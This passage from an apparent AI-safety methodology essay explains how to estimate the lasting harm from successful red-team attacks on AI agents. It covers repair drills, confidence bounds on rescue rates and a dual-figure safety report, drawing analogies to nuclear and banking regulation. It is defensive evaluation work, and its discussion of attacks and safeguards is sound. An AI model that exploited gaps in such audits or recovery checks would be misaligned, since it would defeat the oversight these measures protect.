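A drill can also fail to test anything, for example if a colleague overwrites the planted change before the next audit. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) reports a fault-injection experiment in which 55 of 450 runs received no fault. Faults reduced the agents' task scores by 60% with those runs included and by 67% without them. The 55 runs were not a random sample, because in 29 of them the agent had never used a tool. A company should decide how to treat such drills before it sees the results.

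### Timing the repair

Staff should carry out and time the whole repair in each drill. A safety estimate should use these measured times rather than a target such as OpenAI's 30 minutes for alerts.

*Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) explains how to design, conduct and evaluate such exercises. It covers exercises within a single organisation, but a rescue may depend on several, as in the Hugging Face breach. NIST, the US standards institute, also advises organisations to improve their recovery plans by learning from incidents elsewhere.

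Safety estimates need to count attacks that cannot be repaired separately from the rest. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents handle risky requests, rates scenarios by how fully people could restore whatever the action affected. A red team could rate each successful attack in a similar way. Without such ratings, a high average rescue rate might hide a few attacks that staff can never undo.

### How many drills are enough?

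Suppose a company runs 30 independent drills and staff succeed in all of them. If they fail with probability f in each drill, the chance of 30 rescues in a row is (1 − f)^30. At 95% confidence, the upper limit for f is the value that makes this chance 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

Multiplying a 10% success rate by 9.5% gives about 1%, so thirty perfect drills can justify cutting the estimate from 10% to about 1%, but no further. Medical researchers use a quick approximation called the *rule of three*, which divides three by the number of trials and here gives 10% instead of 9.5%.

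The next table shows the lowest safety estimate that different numbers of drills could support, if the success rate is exactly 10%.

| Number of drills | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

These numbers apply to one kind of attack. If the company divided its 30 drills equally among five kinds, staff would face each kind only six times. Even six rescues out of six would be consistent with a failure rate of 39%, so the estimate for each kind of attack could fall only from 10% to 3.9%. The 50 recovery tasks in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* are also spread over many kinds of harm.

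The drills must also be independent. If the same reviewer sees ten similar changes in one week, the company learns much less from the tenth than from the first. Estimates can be unstable even with large samples. In one test in *Application-Level Resilience Modeling for HPC Fault Tolerance* (2017), a program produced the correct result in 62% of 1,000 fault injections but in 78% of 6,000. With 1,000 independent trials, the margin of error should have been only about three percentage points.

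The calculation so far treats the 10% success rate as exact, but that rate also comes from a test. The simplest way to allow for both uncertainties is to divide the 5% chance of error equally between them. At 97.5% confidence, 50 successes in 500 attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to 13.0%, and 30 perfect drills are consistent with a failure rate of up to 11.6%. The product is 1.5%, which is the lowest estimate the company could defend at 95% confidence.

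This method can be needlessly pessimistic. Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, gives the example of a system that needs both of its components to work. One component passed all six of its tests and the other passed all eight. Multiplying two separate limits shows, at 90% confidence, that the system works at least 42% of the time. Buehler's 1957 method uses both sets of results together and raises this limit to 68%. However, it requires a search through the possible reliabilities of the components, and stopping the search too early can give a limit that is too favourable. Li's algorithm avoids this by reporting only a limit that it can already guarantee. A company without such software should use the simpler method, because its errors are on the cautious side.

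### A report with two figures

A company could report the immediate-loss figure and the figure after rescue side by side. In the running example, perfect weekly audits come in time for 89% of successful attacks, so staff would succeed in about 27 of 30 drills. The report might then look like this:

| | Every successful attack is a loss | Only lasting harm is a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | End of the test run | 90 days after the action |
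| Evidence | 50 of 500 attempts succeeded | The same attempts, and 27 rescues in 30 drills |
| Safety estimate | 10% | 1.0% |
| Upper limit at 95% confidence | 12.5% | 3.4% |

The 3.4% is more than three times the 1.0% estimate because three failures in 30 drills are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26.5%. A reader who saw only the 1.0% would greatly overestimate how much the company knows about its audits.

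Below the table, the company would report how many attempts have unresolved effects and how many successful attacks nobody could have undone. Both numbers are zero in the running example. In the earlier variation where one success in ten is irreversible from the start, the company would report five irreversible attacks out of 50 successes, and the figure after rescue could not fall below 1%. If the red team found several kinds of attack, each column should give the result for the kind that is worst for safety under that column's rule, which may differ between columns.

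Nuclear engineers estimate a similar pair of figures: how often an accident would damage the reactor core, and how often it would also lead to a large, early release of radioactive material. NRC's *An Approach for Estimating the Frequencies of Various Containment Failure Modes* uses the frequency of such releases to measure the risk of early deaths. A damaged core need not harm the public if the containment building holds, just as a successful attack need not do lasting harm if staff undo it in time.

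### Which figure should be the headline?

The immediate-loss figure is simpler, and it is harder to manipulate because anyone with the test environment can repeat the runs. A company could improve its figure after rescue by planting obvious changes, warning the auditors or choosing a short horizon, and outsiders might not notice.

Banking regulators added a simple measure for a similar reason. BIS's *Basel III leverage ratio framework* (2017) explains that many banks took on excessive debt before the financial crisis while their capital still looked strong relative to the estimated riskiness of their assets. Regulators therefore required capital to be at least 3% of total exposure, regardless of those estimates. Banks generally can't reduce the exposure figure by pointing to collateral or guarantees. Similarly, a company can't reduce its immediate-loss figure by counting expected rescues.

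The drawback is that people work to improve the number they are judged on. A safety team judged only on the immediate-loss figure would choose package A over package B, and would have no reason to pay for audits or practise a recall. The figure can also be manipulated, since short runs and a weak red team both lower it.

The banking rules kept the risk-based requirements and added the simple ratio as a backstop. An AI company could likewise set a limit for each figure. The immediate-loss figure seems the better headline figure for now, because hardly anyone has drill results to support the other figure, but companies should not use it to choose their safeguards.

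Suppose the limits are 15% for successful attacks and 2% for lasting harm. Package A meets the first limit but fails the second, because all of its 8% could become lasting harm. Package B meets both on its best estimates, but its upper bound for lasting harm is 3.4%, which exceeds the 2% limit. If staff kept succeeding in 90% of drills, the company would need about 200 drills to bring that bound below 2%, which would take about a year at four drills a week.
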